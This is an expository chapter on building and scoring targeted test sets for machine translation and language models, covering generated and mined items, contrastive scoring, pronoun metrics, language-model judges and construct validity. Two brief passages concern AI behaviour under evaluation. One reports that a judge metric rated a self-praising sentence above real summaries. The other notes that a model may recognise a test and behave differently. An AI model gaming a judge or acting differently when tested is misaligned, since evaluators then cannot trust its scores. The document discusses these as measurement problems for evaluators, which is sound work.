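A language model can write varied sentences without templates. Ferrando, Sperber and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation*, used ChatGPT to make tests for nine kinds of content, including decimals, currencies, web addresses and idioms. They prompted it with three example sentences and asked for ten more on different topics, each with one instance of the content in square brackets. A program removed duplicates and any item with more than one sentence or more than one instance of the content. The researchers repeated the prompt until they had 1,000 sentences of each kind. Between 62% and 89% of the sentences passed the filters.

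The sentences varied more than the content they were meant to test. The 1,000 currency sentences contained only about 52 different currencies, or 5.2% of the total number of sentences. If a system always mistranslates the code for the Brazilian real, it will fail every sentence about the real for the same reason. Ferrando and colleagues therefore calculated a pass rate for each currency and averaged those rates, so common currencies would not dominate the score.

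ChatGPT also listed acceptable translations of each number or unit, and a program searched for them in the output. For idioms, where a complete list would be too long, ChatGPT wrote one correct and one overly literal translation, and a program measured which was closer in meaning to the output. The researchers checked 100 passes and 100 failures by hand for each kind of content. Most of the tests were reliable, but the lists for units, large numbers and currencies lacked many correct answers. After the researchers corrected the lists once, few errors remained in a new sample.

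The idiom test was much worse. Of 100 English-to-German translations that it had passed, 59 were wrong, and for Spanish the figure was 50. The sentences looked suitable and the scores plausible, so an evaluator who skipped the hand check would have had no reason to distrust them.

The tests for numbers, where the checks were more reliable, showed a difference that ordinary metrics had missed: the smaller of two models from the No Language Left Behind project was significantly better at translating whole numbers. It had 600 million parameters, and the larger model had 3.3 billion. On a general English-to-German test, the larger model scored 44.4 on a variant of BLEU, against 38.9 for the smaller one, and COMET also ranked it higher. Some failures on the number tests were matters of convention, though. A commercial system lost points in Spanish for writing 12,577 with a comma, which is normal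 in some countries.

Current models are much stronger than the ChatGPT of 2023 and should make fewer mistakes in writing sentences and listing answers, but a person still has to decide what the sentences should test.

### Deciding which failures to test for

Isabelle and colleagues took their list of phenomena mainly from linguists' long-standing research on where English and French diverge. Such a list is systematic, and an expert can write it before seeing any system output. It may include constructions that systems translate easily or that readers rarely see, and it will omit errors that have nothing to do with grammar.

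Error analysis starts from what systems get wrong. Voita and colleagues had people judge 2,000 sentence pairs and learned which errors were common enough to deserve a test set. But a sample of that size would probably contain no example of an error that occurs once in 10,000 pairs. The results also depend on the system analyzed, and a later system may make different mistakes.

Whatever the source of its items, a targeted set can measure only the failures that those items can trigger and its scoring can detect. Isabelle and colleagues knew that neural systems of the time did worse on long sentences, but their set could not show this because they had kept every sentence short. They had also deliberately excluded rare words, so a system could pass all 108 items and still fail on both long sentences and rare words. People reading the answers to a targeted test can sometimes notice a new kind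 of failure, but a yes-or-no question about agreement draws their attention away from other errors.

Language models may be a poor source of further ideas, because they seem to be bad at predicting what they will get wrong. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected difficult translation items, each with human-written rules describing the mistakes that a good translation must avoid. Language models passed an average of 7.2% of the items. When the models wrote their own rules for each text before translating it, they passed 12.9%. When they were given the human-written rules, they passed 89.8%.

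Some of the human-written rules nearly state the answer, such as one explaining that *babka* means a pastry in that sentence, so the last figure overstates how much a simple warning would help. Still, the models could usually produce an acceptable translation once they knew what to look for. A test writer who relies on a similar model for ideas is likely to miss the same problems. During the collection, reviewers usually rejected items and rules written by language models because they were too generic or missed the main difficulty.

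### Finding hard items without a list

One alternative is to select difficult texts without specifying what makes them difficult. The WMT organisers did this in 2025, as Kocmi describes in a report subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". They used a model trained to predict from the source text alone how well systems would translate it. They scored each paragraph, averaged the scores over each document and kept the documents with the highest predicted difficulty. People then removed garbled texts.

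The organisers needed far more text than they would use. For the speech test, they collected about 2,700 videos per language and took a short extract from each. They discarded 90% of the extracts at the sampling stage and about two thirds of the rest by hand. They had too little literary, educational and dialogue text to select from it this way. For English news, they also restricted the search to opinion pieces, which tend to use more complex language than plain reports.

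Speech was the hardest material in the evaluation and literature the easiest. Kocmi suspects that errors in the automatic transcripts made speech hard, so part of the difficulty probably came from recognising the words rather than translating them. A prediction of difficulty does not separate these causes. It also depends on what has been difficult in the past, and averaging over a document can hide one hard sentence among many easy ones.

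Zouhar and colleagues collected test items from users. By September 2026, their Last Translation Benchmark had 3,456 accepted items in 109 languages from 260 contributors. A contributor enters a text that seems hard to translate and writes a correct translation. The website then shows translations by up to ten models, and the contributor writes rules describing the models' mistakes. A language model checks every translation, including the contributor's, against the rules. The contributor can submit the item only if their own translation passes and at most two of the models' translations pass. Another contributor who knows both languages then reviews the item, checking that the errors are serious and that an expert translator could avoid them.

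One item is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." All the leading models shown for it used the Czech word *sestry*, which wrongly implies that the nurses are women. Another item is the Italian question *Come si dice formaggio in inglese?* Most models translated it as "How do you say cheese in English?", which contains its own answer. They should have left *formaggio* in Italian.

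Two linguists derived a list of difficulties from a sample of the items, and a language model then labelled the remaining items. Many involved familiar problems, such as metaphors and words with several meanings. Others involved things that existing tests had seldom covered, including internet slang and sentences about language itself. Isabelle and colleagues worked in the opposite order, starting with a list of phenomena and deriving the items from it.

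Contributors made about ten attempts for each item they submitted. Computing cost $0.12 per accepted item, or about $400 for the whole benchmark. The main resource required was the time of these volunteers, who could become co-authors after ten accepted items.

On 911 text items chosen for evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 42%, GPT-5.6 Sol 32% and Google Translate 2%. The scores are low partly because contributors could submit an item only if most models on the website failed it. But models that contributors had never seen also did badly. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed 19%, so the items are not hard only for the models used to select them.

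Zouhar and colleagues also asked 22 bilingual people to rate a sample of the translations out of 100. Without the rules, they gave the human translations an average of 81 and Gemini's 77. After reading the rules, they gave averages of 91 and 68. At first, the raters had either overlooked many of the errors or thought them less important than the contributors did. The benchmark also contains some puzzles, such as an English sentence without vowels that a model must translate into German without vowels. The researchers present the benchmark as a stress test, and its pass rate does not show how often an ordinary user receives a bad translation.

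### Choosing a method and a number of items

The table compares the four main ways of obtaining items for a chosen phenomenon.

| Source of items | Coverage | Cost | Naturalness | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write them | Any phenomenon the experts know, in fine detail, but often few items of each | High, for writing and often for judging answers | Usually short, artificial sentences | Missing failures that the experts did not expect |
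| Programs mine them from text | Phenomena that a rule or parser can recognise, with up to thousands of items | Low once the rules exist, plus a hand check of a sample | Real text | Including irrelevant sentences and missing the hardest relevant ones |
| Programs alter items or fill templates | Changes with a predictable effect on the answer, in almost any number | Low, plus the work of designing the changes | From nearly natural to stilted | Damaging the meaning or leaving clues to the answer |
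| Language models write them | Anything a prompt can describe, with a thousand or more items | Low, plus hand checks of items and answers | Fluent but often repetitive | Repeating the same content and sharing the tested models' blind spots |

Researchers can combine these methods. For example, they could mine real sentences to learn how often a phenomenon occurs, have a language model write more examples of the rare types, and ask an expert to check a sample of both the mined and the generated sentences.

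The number of items should depend on the smallest difference between two systems that would affect a decision. If d is that difference and c is the share of items on which the systems' outcomes differ, the earlier formula for 80% power becomes

n ≈ 7.84 × c / d²

Without a pilot test, 0.5 is a cautious value for c, because two equally accurate systems with unrelated errors would differ on at most half the items. The evaluator then needs about 100 items to detect a 20-point difference. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 390 items, or about 160 if the systems differ on only 20% of items in a pilot test.

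These numbers apply to each phenomenon that gets its own score. The DFKI suite's minimum of 20 items can reliably detect only a difference of about 44 points or more between two systems if their outcomes differ on half the items. Eight items can show little more than whether a system nearly always fails.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If the currency largely decides whether a translation is right, the effective sample size of Ferrando and colleagues' 1,000 currency sentences is closer to 52 than to 1,000, and adding currencies would help more than adding sentences with the same currencies. If 15% of the sentences in a mined set lack the phenomenon, the evaluator needs about 1.4 times as many items, assuming c stays the same.

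## How answers on a targeted test set are scored

A targeted test set leaves out sentences that don't test the capability, but a general metric still scores every word in the sentences that remain. That is why BLEU rose so little on the ContraPro sentences when pronoun accuracy improved. The evaluator needs a score that depends almost entirely on the tested word.

Learned metrics only partly solve this problem. They predict human ratings, and a person may mark a sentence down heavily for a single wrong word. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2023) compares an English-to-German system that translates each sentence separately with one that reads several sentences at a time. The second system's COMET score (multiplied by 100) was 0.5 points higher on ordinary news and 11.1 points higher on the ContraPro sentences, so COMET does respond to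 pronouns when the text is full of them. But the score was also 3.3 points higher on the subtitle sentences that come straight after the ContraPro ones, which should depend less on context. Some of the 11.1 points probably came from other improvements, and the score cannot separate those from better pronoun translation.

### Errors that learned metrics overlook

Some serious errors barely change a learned metric's score. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had a system produce 100 candidate translations of each sentence and used COMET to pick the one most similar to the rest. Errors that the metric barely penalizes can remain in the translations selected this way. For a German sentence saying that a musician left a band in 1970, the selected translation gave the year as 1980. In translations selected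 with the 2020 version of COMET, 7.2% of numbers were wrong, compared with 16.6% for a 2021 version and 4.4% for BLEU.

The researchers then altered human translations in one place at a time, for example by changing a letter or replacing a whole word. Altering a noun lowered the COMET score by 0.232 on average, altering a person's name by 0.068 and altering a number by 0.037. Changing a single digit had the smallest effect and lowered the score by between 0.011 and 0.024. Replacing the whole translation with a second, equally good human translation moved the score by 0.111 on average, up or down, so a difference in wording can easily affect the score more than a wrong date does.

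Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples of such errors, each with a reduced score. The retrained metric was more sensitive to these errors, but it still let through more wrong numbers than BLEU did.

*ACES*, by Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), is a much broader test of metrics, with 36,476 examples of 68 phenomena in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source sentence, a reference, a better translation and a worse one, and the metric must score the better one higher. A tie counts as a failure. The table shows the share of examples that each of three metrics got right, averaged over the phenomena in each category, and the average for all 24 metrics in the main comparison. COMET-Kiwi is a learned metric that receives the source but no reference.

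| Error in the worse translation | BLEU | COMET (2020) | COMET-Kiwi | Average of 24 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something left out | 72% | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| Something added | 87% | 72% | 68% | 65% |
| Mistranslation | 35% | 67% | 80% | 68% |
| Too specific ("car" becomes "BMW") | 8% | 66% | 87% | 66% |
| Too general ("car" becomes "vehicle") | 7% | 56% | 79% | 58% |
| Conflict with knowledge of the world | 12% | 63% | 79% | 64% |
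| Text left untranslated | 68% | 87% | 62% | 70% |
| Wrong language, such as Catalan for Spanish | 83% | 52% | 32% | 54% |

BLEU scored 8% on those examples, far below chance, because the worse translation shared more words with the reference than the better one did. The researchers made the worse translation by changing one noun in the reference, while the better one was a correct paraphrase. COMET-Kiwi did well on those examples but badly on the wrong-language ones, where a fluent Catalan sentence has the same meaning as the Spanish one.

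Some examples can be solved only by reading the source. In one, the German source has *Bäckerin* (a female baker), the reference has only "baker", and the metric must choose between "female baker" and "male baker". For occupations associated with men, one version of Google's metric MetricX chose the "male" translation in 97% of cases, whether the source noun was masculine or feminine. COMET-Kiwi was right in 97% or 98% of these cases. A metric can therefore choose wrongly because the reference leaves out the distinction being tested.

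Later metrics are better but still make many mistakes on single sentences. Avramidis, Manakhimova and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Metrics are better in evaluating Linguistic Errors on LLMs*, paired right and wrong translations of items from the DFKI suite. The best metrics ranked about 81% of the English-to-German pairs correctly, averaged over categories. GEMBA, which has a language model list the errors in a translation, ranked 69.7% correctly, slightly less than a metric that simply counts matching character sequences. It had the highest score of any metric on German negation, 97.4%, but scored 42.5% on Russian negation, a weakness that testing only on German would not have revealed. Ties may explain part of the low Russian score, since GEMBA gives both translations the same score when it finds no error in either.

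*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version of Google's metric, which was trained partly on artificial examples of errors that are rare in ordinary training data. These examples help only with the errors that somebody thought to include. The metric's ranking of two German translations of the same English text, ties included, matched that of professional raters in 55% of cases, compared with 53% for its predecessor. The match was much closer for whole systems, because random scoring errors on single texts average out. A consistent failure to detect, say, wrong digits would remain however many items the test has.

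Language models can now mark translation errors about as well as experts can. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had professional linguists mark every error in 600 English-to-Russian translations, with three linguists per translation. An expert found 47% of the errors a colleague had marked, and 65% of the severe ones. A system combining the reports of three language models found 60% and 82%, at about a twentieth of the cost and with no more false alarms than an expert. Because the system marks where each error is, an evaluator could count only the errors that involve the tested word. The system would still miss nearly one severe error in five, and the low agreement between experts shows that the results of an open search for errors depend heavily on who does it.

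### Comparing the probabilities of given answers

Contrastive scoring, which ContraPro uses, needs no metric or judge, only the probability that the system assigns to each given translation. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, give the usual formula for a translation Y of a source X:

score(Y) = (1/|Y|) × Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

This is the average log-probability of the translation's tokens, each given the source and the tokens before it. Dividing by the number of tokens, |Y|, matters when the versions differ in length, because each additional token lowers the total.

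Guessing gives 50% accuracy with two options and 33% with three, so the same score can reflect different amounts of knowledge on different tests. Suppose a system knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses at random on the rest. With m options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/m. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to k = 40% on a test with three options, but only 20% on a test with two.

The method takes little compute because the system processes a finished sentence in one pass, whereas generating one takes a pass for every token. Nobody has to read the results, and the scoring program can't mark an answer incorrectly, since the evaluator already knows which version is right. But the evaluator needs the probabilities, and many commercial services return only text. The usual substitute is to show a language model both versions and ask which is better, as Ataee and colleagues did. This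 measures how well the model judges translations, which is a different ability from translating.

A more serious objection is that a system can give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one it is compared with, and still write something else. In the kitchen example, suppose a system gives the first word of the German sentence a probability of 0.05 for *Er*, 0.04 for *Es* and 0.60 for *Das*, a neuter word that would also be wrong. It passes the contrastive item because *Er* is more probable than *Es*, but it would normally write *Das*.

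Contrastive tests can also suggest that a system makes errors it rarely makes. Vamvas and Sennrich tested for two mistakes that are very rare in the output of English-to-German systems: replacing a noun with *Ding* ("thing"), and using the genitive after prepositions that take the dative. One of their systems, a small model trained on a larger model's translations, gave the wrong version the higher score in 5.3% of the *Ding* items and 8.8% of the genitive items, even though it almost never makes these mistakes when it translates.

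The researchers traced the problem to the human-written translations in the items. On the *Ding* items, the small model's own translation was about twelve times as probable, per token, as the version it preferred, so the test was comparing two sentences that the model would hardly ever produce. When they built the items from machine translations instead, the two failure rates fell to 1.3% and 0.4%. For an error that systems do make, dropping the negative prefix *un-*, the failure rate fell from 21.7% to 6.1%.

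The machine-made items may be somewhat easier, because the researchers could keep only those they could check automatically. The *un-* set, for example, shrank from 408 items to 180. Vamvas and Sennrich still see a use for human-written pairs, which show how a system handles text unlike its own. This matters when, for example, a translator edits the first half of a sentence and the system has to complete it.

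Post and Junczys-Dowmunt found the opposite error, with contrastive scores overstating what systems could do. They had systems translate the ContraPro passages freely and counted an answer as right if the output contained the correct pronoun and neither of the wrong ones. Their context-aware systems differed in where the training documents came from. Some documents were existing translations from the web, and others were back-translated, meaning the researchers had a machine translate genuine German text into English.

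| Source of training documents | BLEU, news | COMET, news | Contrastive accuracy | Correct pronoun, free translation | Correct pronoun, given the German before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single sentences) | 37.2 | 61.6 | 50.0% | 33.2% | not reported |
| Web translations | 37.5 | 62.1 | 71.6% | 41.9% | 67.5% |
| Both | 37.9 | 62.1 | 76.5% | 47.8% | 72.2% |
| Back-translated text | 37.0 | 62.1 | 77.9% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

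The last two systems differ by 1.4 points in contrastive accuracy and by 22.7 points in free translation. These two columns are not strictly comparable, because the contrastive column covers all 12,000 items and the free-translation column covers only those whose antecedent is in an earlier sentence. For the final column, the researchers used the same items as in free translation but supplied the correct German text up to the pronoun, and the difference between the two systems almost disappeared. The choice of items therefore doesn't explain the large gap in free translation. A contrastive test also supplies the text up to the pronoun, so it can hide a system's inability to translate that far by itself.

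When the antecedent was in an earlier sentence, the system trained on both sources wrote *es* correctly in 94% of cases, but *sie* in only 30% and *er* in 21%. The system trained on back-translated documents got 89%, 65% and 59% for the same three pronouns. The two systems had the same COMET score on news, and the weaker one had a slightly higher BLEU score.

Contrastive scoring still seems reasonable for comparing versions of one system during development, but risky for comparing systems with different training. When Post and Junczys-Dowmunt trained models of one design in ten sizes on the same kind of data, contrastive accuracy rose from 65% to about 75% and the share of correct pronouns in free translation rose from 58% to 69%. The two measures mostly rose together.

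### Finding the tested word in free output

Checking free output for a word works only if the evaluator can list the acceptable words. On Voita and colleagues' items about formal and informal address in Russian, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's best system ranked the right version highest 95.0% of the time but produced the expected word only 16.9% of the time. Much of this gap probably comes from the check, since a system can keep to the formal "you" but use a different verb from the one in the answer.

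Even pronouns often have more than one correct translation. In "I have a bicycle. It is red.", the French for "it" is *il* if the system translated "bicycle" as *vélo* and *elle* if it chose *bicyclette*. A check against a reference with *vélo* would reject the correct translation with *bicyclette*. Guillou and Hardmeier (2018), in *Automatic Reference-Based Evaluation of Pronoun Translation Misses the Point*, measured how often this happens. They took 250 English pronouns from recorded talks, had two French speakers judge each one in French translations by eight systems, and compared these judgements with APT, the pronoun score that Huo and colleagues later used.

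APT's assessments differed from the judges' on 473 of 1,994 translations (23.7%). They were wrong in only 9% of cases where the pronoun was identical to the one in the reference, but in 46% of cases where APT marked the pronoun as incompatible with the reference. Most of its errors were therefore good translations marked as wrong.

The paper that introduced APT reported a strong correlation with an earlier human evaluation, and Guillou and Hardmeier also found a high one, 0.91 over the eight systems and the reference. But APT seriously misranked three of the systems. It gave the two neural systems 36% and 42%, below a rule-based system at 44%, although the judges accepted 58% and 62% of the neural systems' pronouns and only 47% of the rule-based system's. A developer who used APT to choose among these three would have picked the rule-based system, which had the lowest share of accepted pronouns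 of all eight.

Guillou and Hardmeier recommend accepting matching pronouns automatically and sending everything else to a person. On their data, people would have had to check 833 of the 1,994 translations, about 42%. Automatic acceptance would have let through errors in 9% of the matches, or roughly 5% of all translations.

Another approach is to train a metric for a single phenomenon. Jwalapuram, Joty and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Pronominal Anaphora in Machine Translation*, collected 97,461 pairs, each containing a reference translation and a real system's English translation with a different pronoun. They trained a neural network to score the reference higher, using its representations of the pronouns in context. The training data did not mark which pronoun was wrong. On test pairs that differed in a single pronoun, the network scored the correct sentence higher 81% of the time,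 compared with 50% for guessing.

The metric's accuracy depended on how common the error was in the training data. It was right in 95% of cases when "it" had replaced "he", but in only 72% when "it" had replaced "that", a rarer and often more debatable change. A metric trained for a rare phenomenon can thus be less accurate on the rarer cases within it. The metric also cannot rate two pronouns as equally good. *Can Your Context-Aware MT System Pass the DiP Benchmark Tests?* (2020) adds that the metric's inventors did not use it to rank systems, which is the usual purpose of an evaluation.

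All these checks start from items already collected. MuDA, a set of programs from *When Does Translation Require Context?* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021), instead finds the relevant words in any translated text, for 14 language pairs. As Mohammed and colleagues describe it, MuDA looks up pronouns, verb forms and markers of formality in lists for each language. For repeated words, it matches each source word with its translation and tags pairs that occur more than three times. It tags the reference and the system's output in the same way, and an F1 score measures how well the tagged words agree. As with mining, the evaluator also learns how often each phenomenon occurs.

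Mohammed and colleagues' results for Portuguese show how much a tagger can detect. When they changed how they selected single-sentence translations from Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, COMET rose from 85.6 to 88.5, while the F1 score for formality rose from 12 to 72.

The same results show a weakness, because an older system that read one sentence at a time also scored 75 on formality, about as high as the best models with context. It could not see which form the previous sentences used, so it must have guessed a form that usually matched the reference. Like APT, MuDA gives no credit for correct alternatives to the reference. Fernandes and colleagues found that context-aware systems did only marginally better than others on MuDA's measures. They concluded that the systems handled context poorly, but correct answers that MuDA didn't recognise could also have shrunk the difference.

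### Asking people about one thing

Human judges can accept a correct answer that nobody listed in advance. The question they are asked should be narrow, like the yes-or-no questions that Isabelle and colleagues attached to their sentences. Guillou and Hardmeier told their judges to consider only the pronoun and the noun it referred to, and to ignore other mistakes unless these made a judgement impossible. Even so, the judges accepted only 92% of the pronouns in the human reference translation, so a system that scored 90% on such a test would be close to the practical ceiling.

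Jwalapuram and colleagues also tested how far people agree. They took a reference translation, replaced one pronoun with the one a system had used, and asked people which version had the better pronoun. Participants preferred the original in 80% to 86% of cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.82 to 0.89, or 0.91 to 0.97 with ties excluded. Popov and colleagues' linguists, who had to find every error in a text, agreed on fewer than half of the errors. The two studies measured agreement differently, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that a narrow question makes judgements much more consistent.

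Some participants in Jwalapuram and colleagues' study saw the English text without the source. They agreed with each other about as well as the other participants did, but the two groups had trouble with mostly different items. Judges can therefore agree with each other without having the information they need. In one example, "we will miss him" reads well in English, and only the French source shows that "we" should be "I".

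### Language-model judges and their errors

A language model can answer the same narrow question for thousands of outputs, but how well it does depends heavily on the prompt. In Popov and colleagues' experiments, with an older prompt GPT-5.4 found 25% of the errors that experts had marked, and with a new prompt that included carefully checked examples it found 52%. The quality of the examples also mattered, since GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with examples from ordinary WMT annotations than with none.

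Judges can also have biases unrelated to the question. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a metric that uses a neural network to judge whether a summary is good. When they replaced the summary with a sentence stating that it was coherent, consistent and relevant, the score rose from 0.864 for real summaries to 0.905. They also had language models of three sizes rate text by its perplexity. The smallest model gave its best rating to text from a model of its own size, while an unrelated model rated the same text worst. Today's judges are far more capable, but an evaluator can repeat both tests in an afternoon.

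Whatever the cause of a judge's errors, the evaluator can correct for them if their rates are known. Let p be the true rate of a behaviour, s the share of real cases that the judge flags, and r the false-positive rate, which is the share of other outputs that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share q of all outputs:

q = s × p + r × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q − r) / (s − r)

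Epidemiologists correct for imperfect diagnostic tests in the same way. On a targeted test set, the correction is usually small. If a system fails 40% of the items, and a judge has s = 90% and r = 1%, the judge flags 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 36.6% of the items. The formula corrects this to 40%, and a modest error in r would barely change the result.

The same judge is almost useless by itself when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model makes up a quotation in 0.1% of its answers, and the judge reads 100,000 of them.

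| | Made-up quotation | No made-up quotation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The judge reports a rate of 1.09%, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of its flags are false alarms. If the model stopped making up quotations, the reported rate would fall only to 1%.

The formula still works if r is known exactly, since (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) is 0.001, but the evaluator has to estimate r. If people check 1,000 answers without a made-up quotation and the judge flagged ten of them, the 95% interval for r runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected rate could be anything from zero to 0.6%. To estimate r to within 0.05 percentage points, half the rate being measured, people would have to check about 150,000 such answers.

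Having people check the flagged answers takes much less work. They would read 1,089 answers and find the 90 real cases, which removes the false positives without needing to know r. Dividing 90 by s, the share of real cases that the judge catches, gives the estimate of 100. If 1,089 answers are too many to read, people can check a random sample of them, but the margin of error will be wider.

The remaining term, s, is hard to measure for the same reason. Only ten of the 98,911 unflagged answers contain a made-up quotation, so a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about nine times out of ten. Evaluators can instead test the judge on answers they already know contain made-up quotations, including ones they have written themselves. If these quotations are easier to spot than those in the real answers, the judge will catch a larger share of them, and the estimated rate will be too low.

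A second judge can reduce checking. If two judges made mistakes independently, they would both flag only about ten of the 99,900 good answers, along with 81 of the 100 bad ones. But judges built on similar models are likely to misjudge the same answers, so the real number of shared false alarms could be much higher.

Judge error also affects comparisons between systems. If s and r are the same for both systems, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by s − r, here 0.89, and the ranking doesn't change. But s and r may differ between systems. In Avramidis and colleagues' tests, MetricX-24 ranked 80% of the pairs correctly when both translations came from language models, but 73% when both came from older translation systems. An evaluator comparing the two kinds of system should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each.

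## What can make a targeted score misleading

A targeted test set's score can mislead even when the judge grades every answer accurately, because the items may not test what their author intended. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where a "construct" is something that nobody can measure directly, such as personality.

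In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found weaknesses in nearly every paper. About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured the phenomenon, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

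The review recommends that benchmark makers define the phenomenon, measure only that, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify their claim to validity. A targeted set makes only the first of these easier, because "a pronoun whose antecedent is in the previous sentence" is less open to dispute than "reasoning".

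### Surface cues that lead to the right answer

In natural language inference, a model predicts whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right just by checking that the first sentence contains every word of the second, but the same rule gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

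McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were learning this rule from MNLI, a standard dataset for the task. Of its 392,702 training examples, 2,158 fitted the rule and only 261 contradicted it. They therefore built HANS, a set of 30,000 items from 30 templates. The word-overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the items and the wrong answer for the other half.

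BERT, a leading model at the time, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on the three groups of items where the rules work and between 4% and 16% on the three where they fail. Its average over the whole set was about 55%, which looks like guessing, and only the separate scores show that it was following the rules.

Three linguists averaged 97% on the items, and paid online participants averaged 76%. The participants did about equally well whether the rules worked or failed, so the items were not simply too hard.

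Contrast sets can also expose such rules, because an edit usually changes the right answer but leaves most surface cues in place. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points on the edited items. For four of the datasets, the researchers also tested themselves on items that other team members had edited.

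| Task | Model, original items | Model, edited items | Model, all versions right | People, original items | People, edited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Judging whether a view supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Finding who or what a question refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| Applying a text to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

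People lost little on three of the tasks, so the models' losses there mostly reflect a real weakness. On the questions about who or what a text refers to, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so part of the model's drop probably came from harder questions.

The "all versions right" column is stricter because it counts a case only if the model answers the original and every edited version correctly. For one grammatical ambiguity, the model met this standard in just 17.3% of cases. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words belong with "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three belong with "demanded". The model usually gave the same analysis whatever followed "with", although it scored 95.7% on a standard corpus.

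Test writers can also make a cue useless by balancing the items. In Voita and colleagues' set for formal and informal address, a system that ignores the context must score exactly 50%. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a grammar test in 30 languages with 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences in each, so always giving the same answer also scores 50%. Balancing the answers does not remove every cue, though. In four of the languages, sentence length alone would have predicted the answer for 72% to 90% of the items. The researchers found no sign that models did better on the items where length predicted the right answer. The models had not been trained on these sentences, so they had no opportunity to learn the pattern.

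Another control is to give a system only part of the input. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did far better than chance on inference datasets after reading only the second sentence. But a low score on such a check does not rule out shortcuts that need both sentences, such as the word-overlap rule.

### Artificial sentences and changed wording

In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), Marvin and Linzen built grammar tests from templates and conceded that their examples were "somewhat artificial". They used templates because parsers are least reliable on complex sentences, and collections analysed by hand contain too few of them. They also wanted to remove clues that came from meaning, so that a model could identify the correct sentence only by its grammar.

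Ordinary text usually contains clues that artificial items lack, so a system can fail an artificial item and still handle the construction well in practice. HANS includes sentences such as "The senators paid in the office danced", where "paid" means "who were paid". BERT got none of these items right. But people also misread some sentences of this kind, and writers tend to avoid them, so the result is weak evidence of how BERT would handle a news article. A current model may also recognise an artificial item as a test and behave differently.

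Small changes in wording can affect a score. *BiAxisBias* (2026) reports a test of social bias that put the same question to eight models in five equivalent wordings. In 17.1% of 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the model changed its answer at least once. Each model's score varied by 5 to 14 points across the wordings. The models' ranking was mostly stable, so the comparison between them was more reliable than any single score.

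Translating a test changes its wording much more than paraphrasing it does. Evaluators often translate English bias tests, and may take a lower score in Hindi as a sign of less bias. To measure how much rewording alone changes scores, *Lost in Translation* (2026) reworded the English items, then compared the results with those for translations. The drop in other languages was real but came mostly from one dataset, StereoSet. Scores in those languages were as far from neutral as the English scores, so the lower average was not evidence of less bias.

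An evaluator can write each item in any targeted set in several ways and check whether scores differ more between systems than between wordings. Even a small sample of real text containing the phenomenon is a useful second check.

### A few words or templates standing for a phenomenon

Suppose a grammar test checks whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The model gives "are" a probability of 30%, "is" 10%, "exist" 1% and "exists" 5%. It passes the item, but it would have failed if the test's writer had used the verb "exist" instead of "be".

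*Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) uses a similar example to distinguish whether a model applies the rule regardless of the verb from how often it would write a correct form. Here, the model applies the rule to one verb out of two. If it picked one of these four words in proportion to their probabilities, it would be right 31/46 of the time, or 67%. A test that used only "are" and "is" would have shown neither problem.

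A targeted score can depend as much on the choice of template as on the choice of words. On HANS items that break the word-overlap rule, BERT scored 39% when the first sentence joined two nouns with "and", as in "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", but 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. A test set with only one of these templates would have led to a different conclusion about how firmly BERT followed the rule.

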